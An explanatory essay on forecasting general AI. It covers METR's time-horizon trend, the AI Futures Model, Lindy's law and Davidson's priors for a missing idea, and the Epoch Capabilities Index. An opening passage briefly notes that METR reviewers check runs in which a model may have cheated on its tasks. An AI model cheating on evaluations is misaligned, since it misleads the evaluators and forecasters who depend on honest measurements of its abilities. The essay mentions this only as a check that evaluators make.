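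METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.) Then it gives a model suitable tools and runs it on each task six times. A program scores most of the results, and reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

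P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

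METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024 alone, the estimate was 89 days. The models were the same as before, but on the new tasks the estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Anyone who extrapolates the trend is therefore also relying on METR's choice of tasks.

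### From 12 hours to a month

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings (log2(167/12)).

At 89 days per doubling, the remaining doublings would take 338 days, until early 2027. At four months per doubling, they would take until about May 2027, and at 207 days, close to METR's original seven months, until spring 2028. The fastest and slowest rates differ by more than a factor of two, but the dates are only about fifteen months apart because few doublings remain.

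The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. If the true figure is 5.3 hours, a month is five doublings away, which at four months each moves the date to October 2027. If it is 66 hours, models should have reached a month by July 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. She wrote the post because by early March she already felt that this forecast was much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact figure of 12 hours literally.

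A month-long horizon at 50% also means that half the attempts at month-long tasks fail, and an employer may want something more reliable. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be a little over two hours and would have to double 6.3 times to reach a month.

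| Time per doubling | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 207 days | Spring 2028 | August 2029 |

In August 2025, Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The four-month rate now puts that milestone about two months after that date. Higher reliability would take longer. In the formula above, GPT-5's two horizons give a β of about 0.8, which implies a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short. It expects these horizons to follow a similar trend from a lower level.

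The extrapolation also treats every doubling as equally hard. In October, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If models crossed this easy range during the years that a forecaster uses to measure the doubling time, the forecast date will be too early. Outside this range, Fithian found something close to a straight line, as the extrapolation assumes.

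### Why a month is not general AI

A model that passed the one-month mark would still be some way from doing nearly all human cognitive work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a model's horizon for some other kind of work were a hundred times shorter, that work would be 6.6 doublings behind software. At four months per doubling, it would lag by more than two years, even if it improved just as fast.

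METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the project, so a one-month task on its scale would take less than a month for someone who knows the code and the customers. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

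The best models are now also too capable for the tasks to measure them well. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. The month in the worked example is ten times as long as the longest task length METR could then measure reliably.

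METR has been building harder tests. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is a larger update. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make a month-long horizon for software more believable, but they also give us reason to doubt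 that AI will be able to do everything else by the same date.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model tries to get from the horizon to more general abilities by going through AI research. It has three stages.

In the first, the forecasters choose the 80% horizon at which a model could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. They call such a system an automated coder. They work out how much effective compute is needed to reach that horizon, then simulate how quickly effective compute will grow. Each simulation draws different values for the uncertain quantities, so the simulations produce a range of dates.

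An automated coder makes experiments quicker to run, but somebody still has to choose which ones to run. The second stage therefore tracks research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. That stage ends when there is a superhuman AI researcher and human researchers no longer add anything.

The third stage simulates how fast the AI then improves itself. With the median settings from December 2025, if only research taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives research would take 20% longer than the one before, so improvement would slow down unless the company also added computing power. In 38% of the simulations, though, each doubling was quicker than the last.

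The milestone closest to general AI is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters test for this by asking whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The step from research skill to general ability matters most for general AI, but the forecasters warn that it is "very rough" in their model.

The forecast date for an automated coder depends mostly on three inputs: the current doubling time, the required horizon, and whether doublings get faster. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, showed the effect of changing two of these. His own settings assumed that doublings get faster. When he assumed a constant doubling time instead, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also set that doubling time at about four months, the date moved back to 2030.

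An example with invented speeds shows why. It starts from the two-hour 80% horizon estimated above for Opus 4.6 and assumes that an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, which is 9.8 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the coder arrives in May 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in spring 2028. Raising the requirement to three years adds six months in the first case but only about two in the second. If doublings kept shortening by 10%, infinitely many would fit into 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon would become infinite by June 2029.

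The forecasters argue that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some date, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. This argument assumes that AI will get that far, so it is reasonable for somebody who already accepts the ordinary-progress hypothesis, but it can't be used to support the hypothesis. It also doesn't show that the doublings have begun to speed up. In METR's 2025 paper, a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Kokotajlo himself thought the recent faster doublings probably weren't the start of such a curve. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, and he thought the companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

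The required horizon is even harder to defend. In the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may be the right response, but it means the gap between the models and the threshold shrank partly because he lowered the threshold. By August the forecasters described "huge weaknesses" in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

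They added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1, and going from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast counts as one doubling. In late 2025 leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and this revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

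### Errors and surprises

Critics had objected that real progress was falling behind the project's earlier forecasts. After GPT-5 came out, a reader replying to tdo pointed out that the accelerating curve in AI 2027 had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The forecasters accepted part of this criticism. When they later pushed their forecast back, they attributed about 0.6 years of the delay to slower growth in the 80% horizon. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

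Mistakes in the earlier model mattered more. It assumed that research doesn't get harder as the easy ideas run out, ignored the computing power that experiments need, and contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI was already helping. Correcting just its treatment of AI's help with research moved the forecast date about two years later. The forecasters reported all of this themselves. In December 2025 one of them, Eli Lifland, adjusted the new model's results, moving his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and partly because good training data might run short.

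In November 2026 the model was wrong in the other direction, having underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

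That date may be unreliable. The model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, so the model itself may be wrong, and its few matching simulations may be right for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the flaw but reached no firm conclusion. They also made simple extrapolations from research taste, coding uplift and Anthropic's own automation figures, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But much of this depends on one report about one company, and Mother Jones says Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in it. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that with exponential growth, small changes in the acceleration can produce very different dates.

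### What these methods take for granted

Biological anchors, horizon extrapolation and the AI Futures Model all assume that the quantity they measure rises with generality. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any current measure rises this way. Nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each unit is the same amount of progress, as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming. A straight line on a chart of time horizons could therefore correspond to steady, slowing or accelerating progress in what people care about.

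Some evidence suggests that the recent acceleration is narrow. Epoch AI found the acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Another Epoch report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

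The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does inside the companies that build it. He relies partly on figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

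We can put these percentages into METR's formula, taking three hours and six hours as the typical task lengths. The 50% horizon is then just under an hour in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. Both are far below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 managed on METR's tasks in February, but the horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. At that rate it would reach a working month around May 2029, two years later than in the four-month calculation above. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17, which fits Naam's complaint that reliable performance on real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

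Two data points per curve give only a very rough estimate, and the 80% figures are well outside the range that OpenAI measured. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Part of the gap in level probably exists because OpenAI's staff know their own projects, whereas METR times newcomers. Still, a forecast of when AI can do whole jobs should probably start from a figure closer to two hours than to twelve.

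All three methods also assume that no new obstacle lies beyond what anyone has measured. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's data begin in 2019, so the rule would allow extrapolation into the early 2030s. But the forecasts also extend the trend to tasks much longer than any in the data, and the rule covers only calendar time. A model may manage a 12-hour task with good notes but may need to learn as an employee does to complete a year-long project.

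Kokotajlo thinks the two most plausible limits of current methods are this kind of learning and learning from less data, but he isn't sure that either would stop AI from automating research. A company could regularly update a model's weights, let it manage huge collections of files, and train it on what thousands of its copies had learned at work. If that were enough to automate research, AI could then help find whatever was still missing. In December 2025 he nevertheless gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050, and Lifland moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Both set these figures by judgement, because a chart of progress that has overcome every obstacle so far can't show how likely the next one is to stop it.

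## How long the wait is if an idea is missing

If one of those obstacles does need a new idea, the date of general AI depends on when somebody finds it. Important ideas sometimes arrive in quick succession. The transformer, for example, appeared only five years after AlexNet. So the need for a new idea doesn't imply that general AI is too far off to worry about, although people who think an idea is missing often draw that conclusion.

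In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate the wait. He starts with a list of landmarks on the way to today's language models:

- neural networks, in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between input and output, in 1967
- modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, in 2010
- the transformer and the large language model, in 2017
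- training on people's ratings of answers, which led to chatbots, in 2022
- chain-of-thought reasoning, in 2024.

He treats these as branches of a family tree and asks how far back general AI would split off from language models. He thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. For LeCun, Marcus and other critics of language models, the missing idea might be about as big as the transformer or deep learning itself.

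### Lindy's law

Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough of the right size came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

One way to get this formula is to assume that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the remaining wait is longer than *t* whenever that share is below a/(a + t).

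Setting the formula equal to one half gives a median wait of *a*. Setting it equal to three quarters gives *a*/3, so there is a 25% chance that the idea comes within a third of the time already passed. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally big idea is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so the median wait for an idea as big as that is sixteen more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five.

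So somebody who is sure that general AI needs another idea of this size should still give a 25% chance that the idea comes in the next three to five years. Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough expect general AI in about the same time. But that is their central estimate, and the idea has only a 25% chance of coming by then, so needing it would still make early general AI a good deal less likely. Counting from the transformer, there is also a 25% chance that the wait for the idea is more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it is more than 81.

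A simpler assumption is that such ideas arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−t/9), or 28% within three years and 63% within nine. If general AI needs two of them, the chance of getting both within nine years is 26%.

The two methods give similar forecasts for the next three years but very different ones for the next thirty. A forecaster who uses a constant rate assumes she knows how often ideas come, so she doesn't revise that rate after nine years without one. If she uses Lindy's law, she treats the rate as unknown, and each year without an idea makes a slow rate more likely.

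### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Lindy's law can give badly wrong estimates when we already know something about how long similar things last. Tom Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. It would be a mistake to guess that it will stand for only one more month, because most buildings last much longer.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed a method that includes this kind of knowledge. He was forecasting AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human would cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year this person hears how much research the field has done and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

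Davidson treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/p + n)

where *p* is the chance that the first trial would have succeeded, as judged before anyone had tried. The traditional choice, Laplace's rule of succession, sets *p* at one half. With 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, it gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year and 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that by the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%.

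Davidson therefore looked for a more sensible *p* in the history of other ambitious projects. He listed eleven big goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because such a list leaves out failures, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which makes *p* about 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

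If *p* is 1/300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. That chance is 9% if *p* is 1/100 and 1.5% if *p* is 1/1000. The argument that "they've been trying for seventy years and failed" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Someone who expected the work to take centuries should also have expected a few decades of failure, so most of their doubt must come from that original expectation.

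### Counting research instead of years

A year of AI research in 1975 involved far fewer people than a year does now, so in a second version Davidson counts a trial each time the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 1%. A trial takes 10 researcher-years of work when the total is 1,000, and 1,000 when the total is 100,000. Each trial needs more work than the one before, which builds in the assumption that ideas get harder to find.

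He set *p* so that a field growing 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. But AI had been growing at about 11% a year, judging by its published papers. In 1% steps, that is about 10.5 trials a year instead of 4.2, so each calendar year of AI research counts as two and a half ordinary ones. The field has then had the equivalent of 159 years of failure by 2020 and will get another 40 by 2036:

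40 / (300 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

The forecast doubles instead of rising 2.5-fold, because faster growth also means more trials have already failed. Most of the added researchers do ordinary work, but in this model they still make the missing idea likely to be found sooner.

Davidson's third version counts a trial for every 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run, and gives about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. For a missing idea, this makes sense only if bigger computers help people find ideas, as Forethought argues they do for ideas whose benefit grows with scale. Davidson assumed that the price of computing power would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the largest training run in 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. GPT-3, the largest in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million, so the lower cost allowed for about 2,200-fold growth in computing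 power over sixteen years. Computing power would grow that much in five years at the 4.5-fold yearly rate Greenblatt cites, so by this count the field may have used up sixteen years of trials by around 2025 without producing AGI.

Davidson gave the three versions equal weight and added a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. His conservative and aggressive estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%. If there was still no AGI by 2025, the 8% estimate fell to 4.6%.

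These numbers are low mainly because they leave out everything AI systems have learned to do. They are a reasonable starting point for somebody who thinks language models are a dead end and provide no evidence of how far away general AI is. Most people who think an idea is missing still see neural networks and deep learning as real steps toward general AI, so they should start from a higher probability.

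The formula also works for the next big idea, rather than AGI itself. Suppose that in 2017 a forecaster gave an idea as big as the transformer a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the first year. After nine years without one, the chance for the next year is 1/(10 + 9), or about 5%, and the median wait has risen from nine years to 18. If the 10 is replaced by a number small enough to ignore, the formula becomes Lindy's law, which therefore suits a forecaster who started with almost no expectation about how long the wait would be.

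Davidson gives a second reason to think Lindy's law underestimates waits. His formula assumes a particular starting uncertainty about how hard the problem is, but he also finds it plausible to start out more uncertain, in which case each failure counts double. For the transformer, this raises the median wait from nine years to 27 and the 25th percentile from three years to seven. Alexander, by contrast, calls Lindy's law a useful upper bound.

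### Counting insights

Researchers at the Median Group counted past insights instead of years or trials. Their model assumes that AI advances by accumulating fundamental insights, which let a system do more without more resources. They listed the past insights that were at least as significant as the LSTM. These have come at a roughly steady pace since 1945, so the researchers fitted a straight line and extended it. Anyone using the model then has to guess what share of the necessary insights have already been found.

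The guess matters far more than the list. If insights have come at a steady pace since 1945, and researchers have found a share *f* of those they need, then

years remaining = years since 1945 × (1 − f) / f

If the past 81 years produced 90% of the insights needed for general AI, the rest would take another nine years at the same average rate. If they produced 50%, the rest would take 81 years, and if they produced 10%, 729 years. These estimates don't depend on how many insights are on the list. Doubling the list by including smaller insights would also double the number still to come, so the date would stay the same.

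Someone who doesn't want to pick a share can use a Pareto distribution, which belongs to the same long-tailed family as the Lindy formula. Epoch AI recorded the results in its review of forecasting models, which used forecasts from late 2022.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Median Group | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |

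If insights have come at a steady pace since 1945, a Pareto distribution that gives a 15% chance of general AI by 2100 implies a median estimate that researchers have found only about one-twentieth of the insights needed. That is extremely pessimistic, and nothing on the list of insights supports it over a guess of one half. When Epoch AI asked its staff how far they trusted each model, they gave the Median Group's an average weight of 0.03, compared with 0.28 for Davidson's and 0.50 for Cotra's biological anchors.

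Both forecasts were made before GPT-4, and neither method could take it into account. A new model changes Davidson's forecast only if it is AGI or takes more research or computing power to build. It changes the Median Group's forecast only if somebody counts it as an insight or raises their guess about the share.

### Which ideas count

Alexander's list leaves out backpropagation, which became popular in 1986 and is the standard way of working out how to correct each number in a network. This omission makes a large difference when we test his method on the past. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, Lindy's law would have given a median wait of nine more years. On his list, the next landmark came 34 years later, and Lindy's law gives only a 21% chance of a wait at least that long. With backpropagation on the list, the wait was ten years, close to the median.

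The most recent entry matters even more, because Lindy's law uses only its date. If chain-of-thought reasoning was as big an idea as the next one needs to be, the wait is measured from 2024 and its median is two years. If the last big enough idea was the neural network itself, the median wait is about seventy years. The latest landmark is also the hardest to recognise. In 2018 few people would have ranked the year-old transformer with deep learning, and an idea from 2025 might clearly belong on a list made in 2035.

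We could choose landmarks by measured effect instead of reputation. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was the only algorithmic change between 2012 and 2023 equivalent to more than a hundredfold gain in computing power. One such idea in eleven years is close to the rate of one in nine years used above. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain, and a standard 90% interval runs from about one every two years to one every two centuries.

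The table shows how much the choice of method and landmark matters. The rows give the chance that the missing idea, or both missing ideas, will have arrived.

| Assumption | Within 3 years | Within 9 years | Within 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from the transformer (2017) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Lindy's law, from deep learning (2010) | 16% | 36% | 63% |
| Davidson's formula with *p* = 1/10, from 2017 | 14% | 33% | 60% |
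| One idea every nine years, one needed | 28% | 63% | 95% |
| One idea every nine years, two needed | 4% | 26% | 80% |

The last row assumes that the field produces one useful idea every nine years in total. If two groups each look for a different missing idea, and each succeeds at that rate, the chance of having both within nine years is 40% instead of 26%. The chance would be lower than 40% if nobody could start on the second problem before solving the first. For instance, an AI that learns on the job might be possible only after somebody has found a way to learn from much less data.

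Davidson found that, surprisingly, needing more ideas can raise the chance of AGI in the near future. When he raised the number of independent achievements required from one to two, and kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%. With a hundred achievements it was 6.9%. If AGI needs many achievements, it was never likely in the first few decades, so more of the probability falls in later ones. This result holds only because he assumed nothing about how many achievements were still missing. Someone who believes that five big ideas remain should expect a much longer wait, however many the field has already had.

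### Harder ideas and more researchers

Researchers may have found the easiest ideas first, but Alexander argues that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, so the time between advances stays about the same. Davidson cites supporting economic research, which found that the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

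But the balance holds only while the number of researchers keeps growing. With growth of 11% a year, all the work ever done in a field equals about ten years of work at the current size. If the field stopped growing, it would take about a decade to double that total. By then a year of research would add only about 5%, so the field would get half as many of Davidson's trials a year as it does now. (AI systems that do research could keep the total growing, and Alexander expects them to.)

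The wait also depends on what the new researchers work on. A field can grow tenfold while the number of people looking for an alternative to language models hardly changes. Alexander himself says that frontier companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If he is right, counting every AI researcher overstates how fast the search for a missing idea is speeding up. LeCun's and Sutskever's companies are exceptions, and they are well funded, but they are small compared with the effort that goes into improving language models.

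### From the idea to a working system

Turning a published idea into a system that people can use also takes time. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the next idea will take less time, because developers spent most of those five years scaling up and the large computers now exist. If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

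Chain-of-thought reasoning is a useful check on how long the wait might be, because large language models already existed when it appeared. Researchers described the prompting technique in early 2022, and OpenAI released o1 more than two and a half years later, in September 2024. More chips alone wouldn't have removed that delay, which arose partly because reinforcement learning works only on a model that sometimes gets the answer right.

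A more unusual idea could take longer. A method that has to work step by step, as the LSTM does, might run slowly on today's chips. A method that learns by acting in the world might need robots to collect years of experience. But the missing idea may already have been published and never tried at scale. Neural networks with several layers existed for more than forty years before people had enough computing power and data to train them well, and an idea that failed on small computers in 2015 might work now.

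The delay between finding an idea and turning it into general AI matters most for early dates. If the delay is two years, general AI by 2035 requires the idea by 2033. The chance of finding it by then is 44% under Lindy's law, counting from the transformer. If there is a 60% chance that one idea is enough, the forecast for general AI by 2035 is 26%. On these assumptions, the forecaster in the earlier example was reasonable to assume 25% if an idea is missing. With a five-year delay, the forecast would be about 18%.

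### Starting where language models stop

Alexander's second argument would make the wait matter much less. In the past, he says, new paradigms let scaling continue after older methods stopped turning extra scale into results efficiently. Language models still benefit from scale. If they stop, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already have, after which progress will resume from where it left off at about the same rate. The best forecast would therefore extrapolate from language models even if they never become general AI.

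Part of this argument is convincing. A new method would inherit the chips, the data centres and much of the data, and exponential growth would soon make up for even a poor start. If the method began a hundred times less efficient than a well-tuned language model, effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year would close the gap in less than two years. A ten-thousandfold gap would take less than four years.

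The claim about the rate of progress is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs did, so the best-measured change of method also changed that rate. The next change of method could speed progress up or slow it down, and extrapolating from language models would miss either effect.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the confusion would last only a few months. Progress can resume that quickly only if somebody already has the right idea when language models stop improving, and Alexander's first argument makes that far from certain. Suppose they stop in 2029. Lindy's law gives a 25% chance that an idea as big as the transformer will have arrived by then. If it hasn't, the last one will be twelve years old, and the median wait will be another twelve years. A stall would push thousands of researchers into the search, which could shorten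 the wait considerably, but it could also frighten off the investors who pay for the computers. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, and adding backpropagation still leaves a gap of 24 years.

Companies might also see no stall in progress. If the missing ability is something like learning on the job, language models could go on getting better at coding and mathematics for years without acquiring it. Scores and revenue would keep rising, so the companies would have little reason to try the alternatives. Extrapolating from those scores would then predict general AI too early, because the scores would measure progress on tasks that don't need the missing idea.

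## Whether the pace will hold, rise or fall

Forecasts of general AI depend on how fast AI keeps improving, whether or not general AI requires a new idea. Progress sped up sharply in 2024. Shortages of chips and money could slow it around 2030, unless AI is by then doing enough AI research to make up for them.

### The measured pace

The broadest measure of the pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI calculates from nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses the method with which Ho, Denain and colleagues put models that had taken different tests on one scale. The method, item response theory, comes from research on exams. In its basic form,

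P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is two units abler succeeds 88% of the time. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results at once. (Epoch AI applies this formula to single questions in a related index of mathematics. The ECI treats whole benchmarks in a similar way.)

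Epoch's index has no natural units, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, a website that plots the index, old scores can move by a few points because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It later measured the rate from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and found 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

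The faster rate has barely changed since. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. That is 14.8 points a year over the first stretch and 14.9 over the second. (The match is partly luck, since the margins of error are about three points either way.)

Epoch AI also tested whether progress was still accelerating. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at successive dates and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Some accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't rule them out. On a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, progress hadn't sped up. WeirdML V2 gives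 a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions.

One step up followed by a steady rate looks more like the effect of a new method than the start of a feedback loop. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst points out that the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers writing code. Popst also suspects that it is temporary, because companies are expanding computation-heavy methods from a very low starting point. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total computation used in training by only 9%. A second tenfold increase makes the two equal, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. The rate hadn't dropped by mid-2026, but few people outside the companies know how much further they can expand these methods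 before total computation rises sharply.

### The Mythos jump

In April 2026 the pace seemed to rise again. Anthropic's models had improved steadily for two years on the company's own version of the ECI. Then, according to 80,000 Hours, the score of its Mythos Preview model showed a gain in three months that would have taken about six at the earlier rate. If progress had continued at that pace, general AI would have arrived in half the time the old trend implied.

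Anthropic improved the model for another two months and released the result as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Over those months progress returned to the old rate, even though the company's staff were using Mythos Preview in their research. Rob Wiblin's explanation is that Anthropic had trained a much bigger model from scratch, earlier than past trends suggested. It is rumoured to have five times as many parameters as the previous Opus models.

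A rough calculation supports him. At 14 points a year, three extra months of progress is 3.5 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the ECI rises about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of about 2.7. Gaining 3.5 points should therefore take about 1.7 times as much computation as the trend would have provided. A model five times as large, trained on the same amount of text, would use five times as much. If the rumour is true, size alone could more than account for the jump.

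The jump was also much smaller for the industry than for Anthropic. In Epoch AI's table, Fable 5 scores almost five points above Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier, but less than one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April.

Wiblin expects more jumps like this every year or two, whenever a company has enough new chips to train its biggest model yet, with progress following the old trend in between. Two measurements two months apart can't prove that. But anyone who measures the pace from just before such a jump to just after it will overestimate it.

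### Chips, power and money

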